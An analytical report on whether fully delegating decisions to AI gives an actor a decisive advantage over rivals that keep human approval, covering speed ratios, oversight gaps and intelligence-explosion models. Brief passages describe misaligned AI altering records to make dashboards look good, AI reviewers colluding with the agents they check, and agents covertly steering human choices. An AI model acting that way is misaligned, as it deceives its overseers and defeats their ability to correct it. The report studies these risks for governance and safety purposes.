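# Whether an actor that hands all its decisions to AI gains a decisive advantage over rivals that keep humans in charge

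## What do full delegation and decisive advantage mean?

Companies, governments and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, for example by placing orders, writing and running code or proposing military targets. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how much it may do without a person's approval. Under human sign-off, a person must approve each of the AI's actions and decisions before it takes effect. Under full delegation, the AI does the work, reviews it and makes the consequential decisions, with no human approval at any step.

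Two hypothetical distributors of electronic components, A and B, license the same AI model. A lets the model buy and sell on its own authority, while B has a manager approve every purchase, which takes about four hours. When a fire shuts a chip factory, A buys up the spare stock before B's manager opens the request. A month later, the model misreads a supplier's notice and, at both firms, tries to order six years' worth of a part that is about to become obsolete. B's manager rejects the order, but A's goes through and the parts are delivered. Over a few years, does A pull ahead of B, and if so, can it get so far ahead that B and everyone else together can no longer stop it from doing as it likes?

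A is a lone delegator, a single firm, state or military that delegates fully while the others hold back. B is a restrained rival that uses comparable AI but keeps human sign-off on some or all decisions. Most writing about AI and power instead compares those who have a powerful system with those who don't. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Even if he is right, his claim doesn't apply to A and B, since both have it. Any advantage A has over B must come from removing human sign-off.

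### Degrees and components of delegation

A person can approve each of the AI's actions beforehand, as at B. The person can instead watch the AI act, with the power to stop it, or only set a goal (keep the warehouses stocked, hold this stretch of coast) and look at the results.

Having a person watch an AI is closer to full delegation than it sounds, because the AI keeps acting while the person catches up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run, during which the agent was in effect on its own.

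Human approval can also be a formality. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems erodes the abilities an overseer needs. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. A restrained rival whose overseers approve orders this readily still suffers the delay but gets little protection. B's rule helps only if B's manager rejects the orders that should be rejected.

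Most organisations will mix these degrees from task to task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the mixture as a number, a, the share of an agent's actions that no human reviews. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the extent to which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then

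(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the lowest-cost policy is to review everything when the harm h is greater than the review cost c, and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, the best share to delegate is a* = (c − h)/(2βh), provided that falls between 0 and 1. In the worked example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best share is 0.78, so people check about a fifth of the actions. Those numbers imply a β of about 1.3. With the same harm and review cost but a β of 1 or below, full delegation would be best. This is a conceptual model that nobody has fitted to data. It also leaves out competition, since c covers the reviewer's time but not the chips that A bought while B was waiting. Including those in c would raise the best share, possibly to 1.

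A single share hides what kind of thing the AI is doing unsupervised, and here Pistillo and colleagues are more useful. They split delegation inside AI companies into the following parts:

- Work: the AI writes the code or, at a distributor, drafts the purchase order.
- Review: other AI agents check that work for mistakes and for harmful behaviour.
- Decisions: the AI chooses what to pursue ("direction-setting") and gives the final yes or no where a wrong answer would be severe or hard to reverse ("authorization"). Moving into a new line of chips is direction-setting. Committing half the firm's cash to it is authorization.

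By their standard, a handover is complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do all of this without people. The leading AI companies had not reached that point in November 2026, when agents did most of the coding and the first pass of review but people still made the large go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may stay marginally involved in most of a company's work while AI already leads every task in one line of research. A company can therefore count as keeping humans in charge overall even though it has fully delegated part of its work.

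The split also allows a middle course called selective oversight, in which humans approve only high-stakes or hard-to-reverse decisions and AI handles the rest. B could hand over all work and review to AI, but keep its manager to approve the few orders that might ruin the company. The outcome of its contest with A would then depend on how much those few approvals set B back.

### Decisive advantage

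In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a single AI project could end up dictating the future if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, which KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Later authors have tried to define the term more precisely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require the holder to get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to be able to keep doing so indefinitely.

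In contests among firms as well as states, a decisive advantage is an edge so large and lasting that rivals, even together, can no longer stop the leader from getting its way. An edge is any advantage over a rival that remains after subtracting what the actor loses by delegating, and many impressive successes are edges without being decisive.

The most common advantage is higher profit, which is not decisive by itself. If chip distributor A earns higher margins than its rival B for a decade, B may still survive, and even if it doesn't, a government can tax A, regulate it or take its warehouses. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's summary, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold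 rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant, diegocaleiro, replied that a leader needn't match the whole economy if it can control a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. That is a fair correction and it lowers the threshold, but a decade of high profits in chip distribution would still fall far short.

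Leads can also be temporary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that temporary speed advantages turn into permanent strategic positions. It notes that the cost of running AI models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, which lets followers do what leaders did for much less money. Patell and Guest allow that America's adversaries might expect an American decisive advantage to be only temporary. This nearly contradicts their own definition, but the underlying idea is sound, because a short period of superiority becomes decisive only if the leader uses it to disarm or absorb its rivals before they recover.

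*The Manhattan Trap* holds that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. An army whose AI picks targets without waiting for officers might win every battle along a border and still face nuclear retaliation from the enemy's missile submarines. Patell and Guest think the technical conditions for overcoming that threat are demanding, and say it is "not at all clear" that anyone can meet them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI improves in small steps, no single step may be enough to dominate an opponent who is one step behind, and military strength may still depend mainly on who has the most drones and other important weapons. Handing decisions to AI would not by itself give an actor more of those weapons.

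### The argument that competition forces people out

This matters mainly because B may not be able to carry on as it is. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI removes this need if it does those jobs better or more cheaply. In its account, firms come under pressure to hand over authority as well as routine tasks, since AI will eventually make faster and better decisions about investment, supply and resources. Companies that insist on strict human oversight suffer a "significant competitive disadvantage" and perhaps go under. States face the same pressure from other states. Those that delegate outcompete those that resist, then use their wealth to shape law and culture in favour of further delegation. Eventually people can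 no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI ever plotted against them.

The 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* applies this reasoning to armed forces and predicts that commanders will "inevitably" conclude that faster and possibly cheaper machines should replace human operators.

The argument depends on what "significant" means, and Kulveit and colleagues put no number on it. Suppose A and B start at the same size, and A grows faster by one percentage point a year because it has no managers to wait for. A will be twice B's size in about 70 years, which is ample time for B to improve its procedures or for a legislature to act. With a gap of ten points, A gets there in about seven years. With fifty points, it takes under two years, and B is in serious trouble. The gap in growth rates also has to persist. If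 B loses six weeks setting up a good approval system and then keeps pace, it stays six weeks behind and nobody displaces it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted online, also asks how strong the pressure to compete viciously is compared with powerful people's self-interested reasons not to lose control. It argues that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that their leaders can talk to each other, and that the AI, if trustworthy, can warn them where they are heading. The critique also distinguishes delegating decisions from giving up ownership, which Kulveit and colleagues tend to conflate. An owner can let AI make every business decision and still own the business, in which case people lose their jobs and their say in daily operations while the shareholders keep the proceeds. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds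 that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* only reinforce the trend, whereas real societies organise, resist and fight over new technology.

These objections make the argument conditional rather than refuting it. The pressure on rivals that keep humans in charge is as severe as Kulveit and colleagues fear if delegation brings a large and continuing advantage, but the same incentives are too weak to have much effect if the advantage is small or brief.

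### Mistaken AI and misaligned AI

The size of A's advantage depends heavily on what kind of AI makes its decisions. The AI may pursue what its owner wants but sometimes make mistakes, as when the model misread a notice while trying to keep A well stocked and ordered six years of obsolete parts. Or it may not pursue its owner's intent at all, which researchers call misalignment. For example, a model that scored well in training whenever the records showed few shortages might now alter the records, so that A's dashboard looks excellent while the shelves are empty.

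If the AI merely makes mistakes, A can plan for the losses. It can estimate the error rate, keep a reserve to cover the losses, and switch to a better model when one comes out. More capable models should also make fewer such mistakes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing over decisions might even increase the owner's control over events, because a competent and loyal agent gets more of what the owner wants than the owner could get alone.

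Most of that reasoning fails if the AI is misaligned. Greater capability then makes the harm worse, and losses concentrate where nobody is checking instead of falling at random. AI reviewers may not help, since Pistillo and colleagues warn that they can share blind spots with the agents they check, or collude with them. The problem can also compound in an AI company, because a misaligned agent that helps train and test its successor can pass on its misalignment, and each generation is more capable than the last. The company's owners may not control whatever advantage it gains, so A could beat B and A's shareholders could still lose.

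The owner can't easily tell which kind of AI is in charge. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. AI could also fall into a grey zone, where it is persistently a little off target but doesn't seek power. According to the online critique, this zone probably wouldn't last, because millions of AI systems working on the problem would either fix it or prove too misaligned to do so. That seems plausible but far from certain. The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe is different because it can happen while every AI faithfully follows its own instructions. It would be a loss to humanity but would not reduce A's lead over B.

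### What goes into the balance

For a lone delegator the sum looks like this:

edge = gain from speed − losses from error − losses to exploitation − support lost

The gain from speed depends partly on the speed ratio, R, which is how many times faster the lone delegator completes the same work than a restrained rival. Lorries and customers don't speed up to match, so an R of 10 does not mean ten times the profit. Losses from error include those caused by the bad order itself and by later automated decisions based on it.

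Exploitation differs from error because it requires an opponent. The exploitability of a decision policy is how much someone who knows the policy can gain by playing the best response to it. If a supplier learns that A's model buys up a part after any report of a factory fire, the supplier can stock up on that part and wait for the next fire, or plant a false report of one. Lost support covers customers who leave, allies who stop sharing intelligence, regulators who step in and staff who quit.

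Whether an edge becomes decisive also depends on the catch-up time, which is how long rivals need to copy, counter or match what the leader has done. For full delegation, this could be very short. B already has the same model, and its directors can drop the approval rule in an afternoon if A's results are good enough. A then keeps only what it won before B dropped the rule, plus whatever B can't copy by changing a rule.

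## How much speed does removing human sign-off buy?

A's gains before B drops its approval rule depend first on how much faster A works. The standard tool for estimating this is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who explained in 1967 why extra processors speed up a computer less than people hope. The steps that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole process can run. If a program spends a tenth of its running time on steps that only one processor can do, even a million processors will make it at most ten times faster, because those steps still take as long as before.

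Organisations run into the same limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote much of that code, and human review then became a new bottleneck.

### From Amdahl's law to a speed ratio

Suppose that before AI, a purchase at either distributor took 36 hours of staff work, such as comparing quotes and checking specifications, and four hours for the manager's approval. AI now does the staff work 20 times faster. At B, a purchase takes 1.8 hours of AI work plus the same four hours for approval, or 5.8 hours. At A, AI also does the approval 20 times faster, so the original 40 hours become two, making A 2.9 times as fast as B.

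In general, let h be the share of the original time that sign-off took, and s the number of times faster AI does everything else. As a fraction of the original time, B needs h + (1 − h)/s and A needs 1/s. Dividing the first by the second gives the speed ratio:

R = hs + (1 − h)

Suppose A hands all its decisions to AI, while B keeps a manager whose sign-off took 10% of its decision time before AI. If AI works 20 times faster than people, A decides 2.9 times as fast as B. If AI works 100 times faster, A decides 10.9 times as fast. The gap grows because A speeds up with every better model, while B can never become more than ten times faster than it was before AI, even though its manager is no slower than before.

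The gap in hours hardly grows as s rises. At s = 20, A finishes 3.8 hours before B. At s = 100, A needs 24 minutes and B about four hours and 20 minutes, so A's lead is still just under four hours. If A and B are racing for one batch of spare chips, a faster model adds very little to A's head start. The ratio of their times matters when each job must wait for the result of the last one, as in a series of experiments, because at s = 100 A gets through almost eleven rounds while B does one. Most ordinary purchases don't depend on each other, so B can have hundreds of them awaiting approval at once and, if it employs enough managers, complete as many per week as A.

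### Steps that neither side can speed up

A's advantage also shrinks if part of the work takes the same time whoever is in charge. An AI developer waits for computers to finish a training run, a drug company for patients to respond, and an army for ammunition to arrive. If this waiting takes up a share c of the original time, A needs c + (1 − c)/s of that time and B needs c + h + (1 − c − h)/s.

If eight of the original 40 hours went on a laboratory test of sample chips, c is 0.2. With h = 0.1 and s = 100, A takes 8.3 hours and B 12.3, so R falls from 10.9 to about 1.5. Better AI won't help much either, because R can never exceed 1 + h/c. Small values of c already make a large difference, as these speed ratios for h = 0.1 show:

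| Share nobody can speed up (c) | s = 20 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 100.9 | none |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Pistillo and colleagues argue from Amdahl's law that each further step towards full delegation brings a greater speed-up than the last, so holding back becomes a growing disadvantage. The gains do grow, but their size depends on how much time delegation can't remove. If human work falls from 30% of the original time to 20% and then 10%, and AI does the rest almost instantly, the process becomes 3.3, 5 and then 10 times as fast as before AI. Removing the last 10% then removes the limit on its speed. But if a further 20% of the original time remains however much is delegated (c = 0.2), the same reductions make the process 2, 2.5, 3.3 and finally 5 times as fast. Removing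 the last human work still brings the largest gain, but the process becomes only 1.5 times as fast as it was with that work included.

Some of this waiting is for routine steps. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed every second of a 14.6-hour overnight run in which AI agents built 11 features of a phone app and another AI approved their plans. The model was working only 26% of the time. The rest included running tests, building the app and sitting idle between messages. This was one developer's app and one agent at a time, so the percentage may not carry over to other work. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features, so c can be reduced with some effort. B could make the same changes without removing its manager.

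The economist Charles Jones makes a broader version of the argument. He argues that "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else, will keep even very capable AI from raising output quickly. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks a hundred times better and the rest no better. Output rises about ninefold with an elasticity of one half, where the standard model reproduces Amdahl's formula, and 63-fold with an elasticity of one. A required approval is closer to the first case, or even harder to substitute for, because better price comparison can't make up for a missing approval. A firm can, however, shift towards work that needs fewer approvals.

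Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's model of "O-ring automation", named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, accounts for quality as well as time. It multiplies the qualities of all the steps to get the quality of the final product, so one bad step lowers the quality of the whole. If ten steps each go right 99% of the time, the whole job goes right about 90% of the time. If the last step, a careful approver, is replaced with an instant check that is right only 80% of the time, the figure drops to 73%. Gans and Goldfarb also point out that when machines take over some of people's tasks, people can spend more time on the rest and do them better. B's buyers no longer compare quotes, so some of them can help the manager with approvals, which would shorten the queue and perhaps catch more mistakes.

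### How long agents wait for people at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on human delay comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It also found that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

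The study combines employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. According to a Korean-language summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the six-to-one ratio covers only interactive sessions, which employees start themselves. The calculation adds up the hours of any helper agents, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour week for every employee. In the research organisation alone, the ratio was 19 to one. These ratios would be lower if employees worked longer weeks, and higher if they included agents that run without an employee's direction.

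Output rose too, with engineers' code commits (saved batches of changes) reaching 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that code output rose considerably after adoption. Engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. The researchers acknowledge that the timing of adoption wasn't random, so the gain may partly reflect which engineers adopted agents first.

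Because 80% of session time is spent waiting, full delegation could make a single session at most five times faster. An hour-long session contains 12 minutes of work, so without the waiting it would take 12 minutes. This limit doesn't show that Anthropic as a whole would become five times faster. Even for a single session, the real gain would be smaller, because another AI would need time to answer the agent's questions. If Anthropic's sessions were made up like Blahunka's night, a model 100 times faster would raise the limit only to 6.4 times. If the model did all the work in those 12 minutes, with no tests or builds to wait for, the limit would rise to 500 times.

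Removing human sign-off can speed up a company's work as a whole less than it speeds up a single job, because agents run in parallel. Suppose an engineer has five sessions open, each needing 12 minutes of agent work spread over an hour. While one waits for approval, another runs, so all five jobs are done after an hour. Without the engineer, but with only enough computing power to run one agent at a time, the first job would be ready after 12 minutes and the second after 24, but the fifth would still take the full hour. Finishing all five in 12 minutes would require five times as much computing power during those minutes. Many people already run agents in parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the top 1% of the company's users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day by June 2026.

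A restriction at OpenAI in August 2026 had a similar result on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models then fell by 59% in a week. Increased computing power for other models offset about 85% of that drop, though the substitute work may have been worth less.

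People's attention is the scarce resource. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites the study's finding that an Anthropic engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, which is more hours than a week contains. The share of sessions that employees spend managing agents, such as by building monitoring tools or planning other agents' work, has risen from 10% to 22%. Hochstein also notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle session does little harm if the person is doing something more useful.

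### How much of the whole process speeds up

A company's overall pace of progress is a better guide than the hours its agents work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates productivity. Progress appears to have sped up much less than code output. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate from METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, with the company's internal AI probably contributing.

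Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much more speed is available. If AI caused the whole doubling by making some of the work eight times faster, that work made up about 57% of the original process, and the other 43% hasn't sped up. If that 43% is all people deciding and reviewing, with no computing time or other fixed delay, handing it to equally fast AI would make the company four times faster than it is now. The gain falls to 1.6 times if half of the 43% is people and half is computing, and to 1.2 times if only a quarter is people. Nobody outside the company knows the split, and Anthropic's growth in staff complicates the comparison, but none of these figures is close to 10.9. A faster model would raise them somewhat, and if quicker research also leads to better models sooner, a modest ratio could matter more than it appears to.

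Companies in other industries may gain more from redesigning their work than from removing human sign-off. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A rival that keeps humans in charge can also reorganise in this way.

### Delay or useful input

The calculations so far have treated a person's part in the process as time lost. But people at the leading AI companies have already stopped checking most individual actions, so much of what agents wait for there can't be sign-off in the strict sense. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that agents did most of a task from a broad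 request while people supervised and approved the result.

Human review has become even rarer. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. At OpenAI, people review between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' coding runs. For small actions, these companies already resemble A more than B. Their agents are often waiting for a correction, an answer or the next request, and a finished session presumably counts as idle until someone types again.

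OpenAI's figures help to distinguish useful human input from delay. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June (Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 for November). Yet OpenAI also found that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Many of these would probably have failed or come out worse if nobody had stepped in, though OpenAI doesn't report how many. High-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

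By November, agents were finishing 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Success rates varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

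The value of speed depends heavily on these success rates. If a lone delegator works five times as fast as a restrained company, the upper limit from Anthropic's sessions, but finishes only the tasks its agents can complete unaided, while the restrained company eventually finishes every task, the delegator gets about four times as much done in a given period on checks of training runs. It gets 2.3 times as much done at the average success rate and 1.25 times as much on the inference coding, before counting any harm from the failures. These estimates are crude because they mix two companies' data and ignore second attempts. The delegator does better than they imply where a test shows that a job has failed and an agent can try again, but worse where nobody can tell until weeks later.

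People's input may be most valuable on the hardest work. Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the Anthropic workforce study, argued in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (January 2026) that Claude struggled most on the most complex tasks people gave it, which made their direction and oversight more valuable. But the tasks that AI finds hard keep changing. By May, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in Anthropic's coding sessions, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

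Anthropic has also tested its models' judgement directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a poor direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Replacing the researcher would therefore have improved many of the bad decisions but made many of the good ones worse, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often researchers choose poorly, which the test did not measure.

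Human input looks easiest to remove when someone has already defined success. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Within the experiment, though, the agents designed every test themselves. People only chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, both of which they could do before the agents started.

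## Can a head start grow into a decisive lead?

Distributor A can stay ahead of B for decades without threatening it. Suppose delegating decisions to AI makes A 20% more productive in the first year, and both firms then grow at the same rate. Ten years later, A is still 20% ahead, because the gain happened only once.

If delegating decisions to AI permanently raises actor A's growth rate above rival B's, the gap widens every year, though often slowly. If A grows 20% a year and B grows 10%, A's size relative to B's rises by 9% a year and doubles in about eight years. A decisive advantage also has to hold against all rivals together. If A starts with a tenth of the market and everyone else grows at 10%, A needs about 25 years to become as big as the rest combined.

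An actor's growth rate can also rise as the actor gets bigger. An AI developer might achieve this because its product can do the research that improves the product, whereas a chip distributor has no obvious way to do so, since a larger warehouse doesn't raise its growth rate. Pistillo and colleagues quote AI companies' expectation that, once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

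### What a lead of a few months is worth

People usually measure leads in AI in months. If capability doubles every d months, an actor with a lead of m months has 2^(m/d) times its rival's capability. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead gives an actor 1.7 times its rival's capability. If it doubled every month, the same lead would give the actor 8 times its rival's capability.

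So a rival can stay exactly three months behind and still fall further behind in what its models can do. It can even halve its lag to six weeks, and if the doubling time has meanwhile dropped from four months to one, the gap grows from 1.7 times to 2.8. (Being able to do tasks eight times as long doesn't make anyone eight times as powerful, of course.)

Delegation creates a lead of this kind when rivals hesitate to copy it. Let A and B now be AI developers, with A's models improving R times as fast as B's because nobody at A waits for approval. If B drops its approval rule after T months, it has covered only the ground that A covered in T/R months, so A is ahead by

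T(1 − 1/R)

If R is 1.6, one of the rough estimates for Anthropic above, B falls 2.25 months behind by hesitating for six months. A then has about 1.5 times B's capability at today's doubling time, or nearly 5 times if capability doubles monthly. The lead can't be longer than B's hesitation, however large R is, so a short lead becomes decisive only if progress is extremely fast while it lasts.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

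Some researchers expect progress that fast once AI can do all the research that goes into better AI. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that such systems could set off a runaway feedback loop without additional chips.

The loop would start with a company running many copies of an AI researcher on the chips it already owns. The copies find better algorithms, which make the next models more capable or let them run on less computing power. The same chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which look for further improvements. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries run out, so each new one takes more work than the last.

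Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger, and a single number, r, captures this. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose software efficiency is proportional to total past effort raised to the power r, and that twice the efficiency means twice as much research per month. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if r is below 1, they get longer and the explosion fizzles. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this many months:

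| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

At an r of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is impossible, so the process would have to hit some limit before then.

Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past research effort suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They also allow for research to speed up by 2 to 32 times when AI first takes over the research. Overall, they guess there is a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance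 that it compresses more than ten. They reached these estimates by feeding their judgements into a model, and their range for r allows for both an explosion and a fizzle. If progress did become three times as fast, though, a three-month lead would equal a nine-month lead today, or 4.8 times the capability.

The main objection is that testing ideas requires chips. Eth and Davidson consider two forms of it: training a model from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They find possible workarounds for both, such as training for a shorter time or trying ideas out on small models. Tests on small models wouldn't help with algorithms that only work at a scale nobody has reached yet. Anthropic adds that chip production, the electricity grid or the connections between chips could hold progress back, though it thinks a stall is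 unlikely.

A feedback loop would accelerate B in the same way as A, only later. Anthropic expects gains to compound even if people keep choosing the research directions and AI does everything else, which is how a restrained rival like B would work. If r is 2 and B's approvals make each stage take 1.2 times as long, A would reach the limit after 41 months and B after 49. For much of the eight months in between, A could be very far ahead, even though delegation had made it only 20% faster. B would then catch up, unless A had used the time to stop it.

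### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether such a loop has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed its data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

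Since October 2025, scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that non-AI factors probably had some influence in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

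Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two of the proposed alternative interpretations would weaken the case for a feedback loop.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If both inputs rose in proportion, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with his conclusion that AI's own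 share is under half. The distinction between labour and computing power matters for delegation because removing human approvers doesn't give a company more chips.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI did. These models learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to work through a problem before answering. In a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), he points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that capabilities have risen two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others. The delay also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in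 2025, but it doesn't explain why METR, having seen the redacted evidence, thinks AI is the main cause now.

If METR is right about the cause, AI must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from the doubling that software improvements must be arriving 2 to 3 times as fast, because larger training runs also contribute to progress and haven't sped up. Finding software improvements takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, the multiple needed by now is perhaps 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

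Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation implies that further gains in research speed are less useful than they seem. If A's research staff, human or AI, did four times as much work as B's with the same chips, A would find software improvements only about twice as fast, and its models would improve at somewhat less than twice B's rate.

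Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages. More capable models now seem to add much more research labour than he had thought, and that labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by computing. He takes this to rule out the strictest bottleneck views, on which extra labour achieves little unless computing speeds up too. If Tadepalli is right that research computing grew alongside labour, the evidence against those views is weaker. Bottlenecks could still appear later, and Davidson thinks it "could go either way" whether progress keeps accelerating. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

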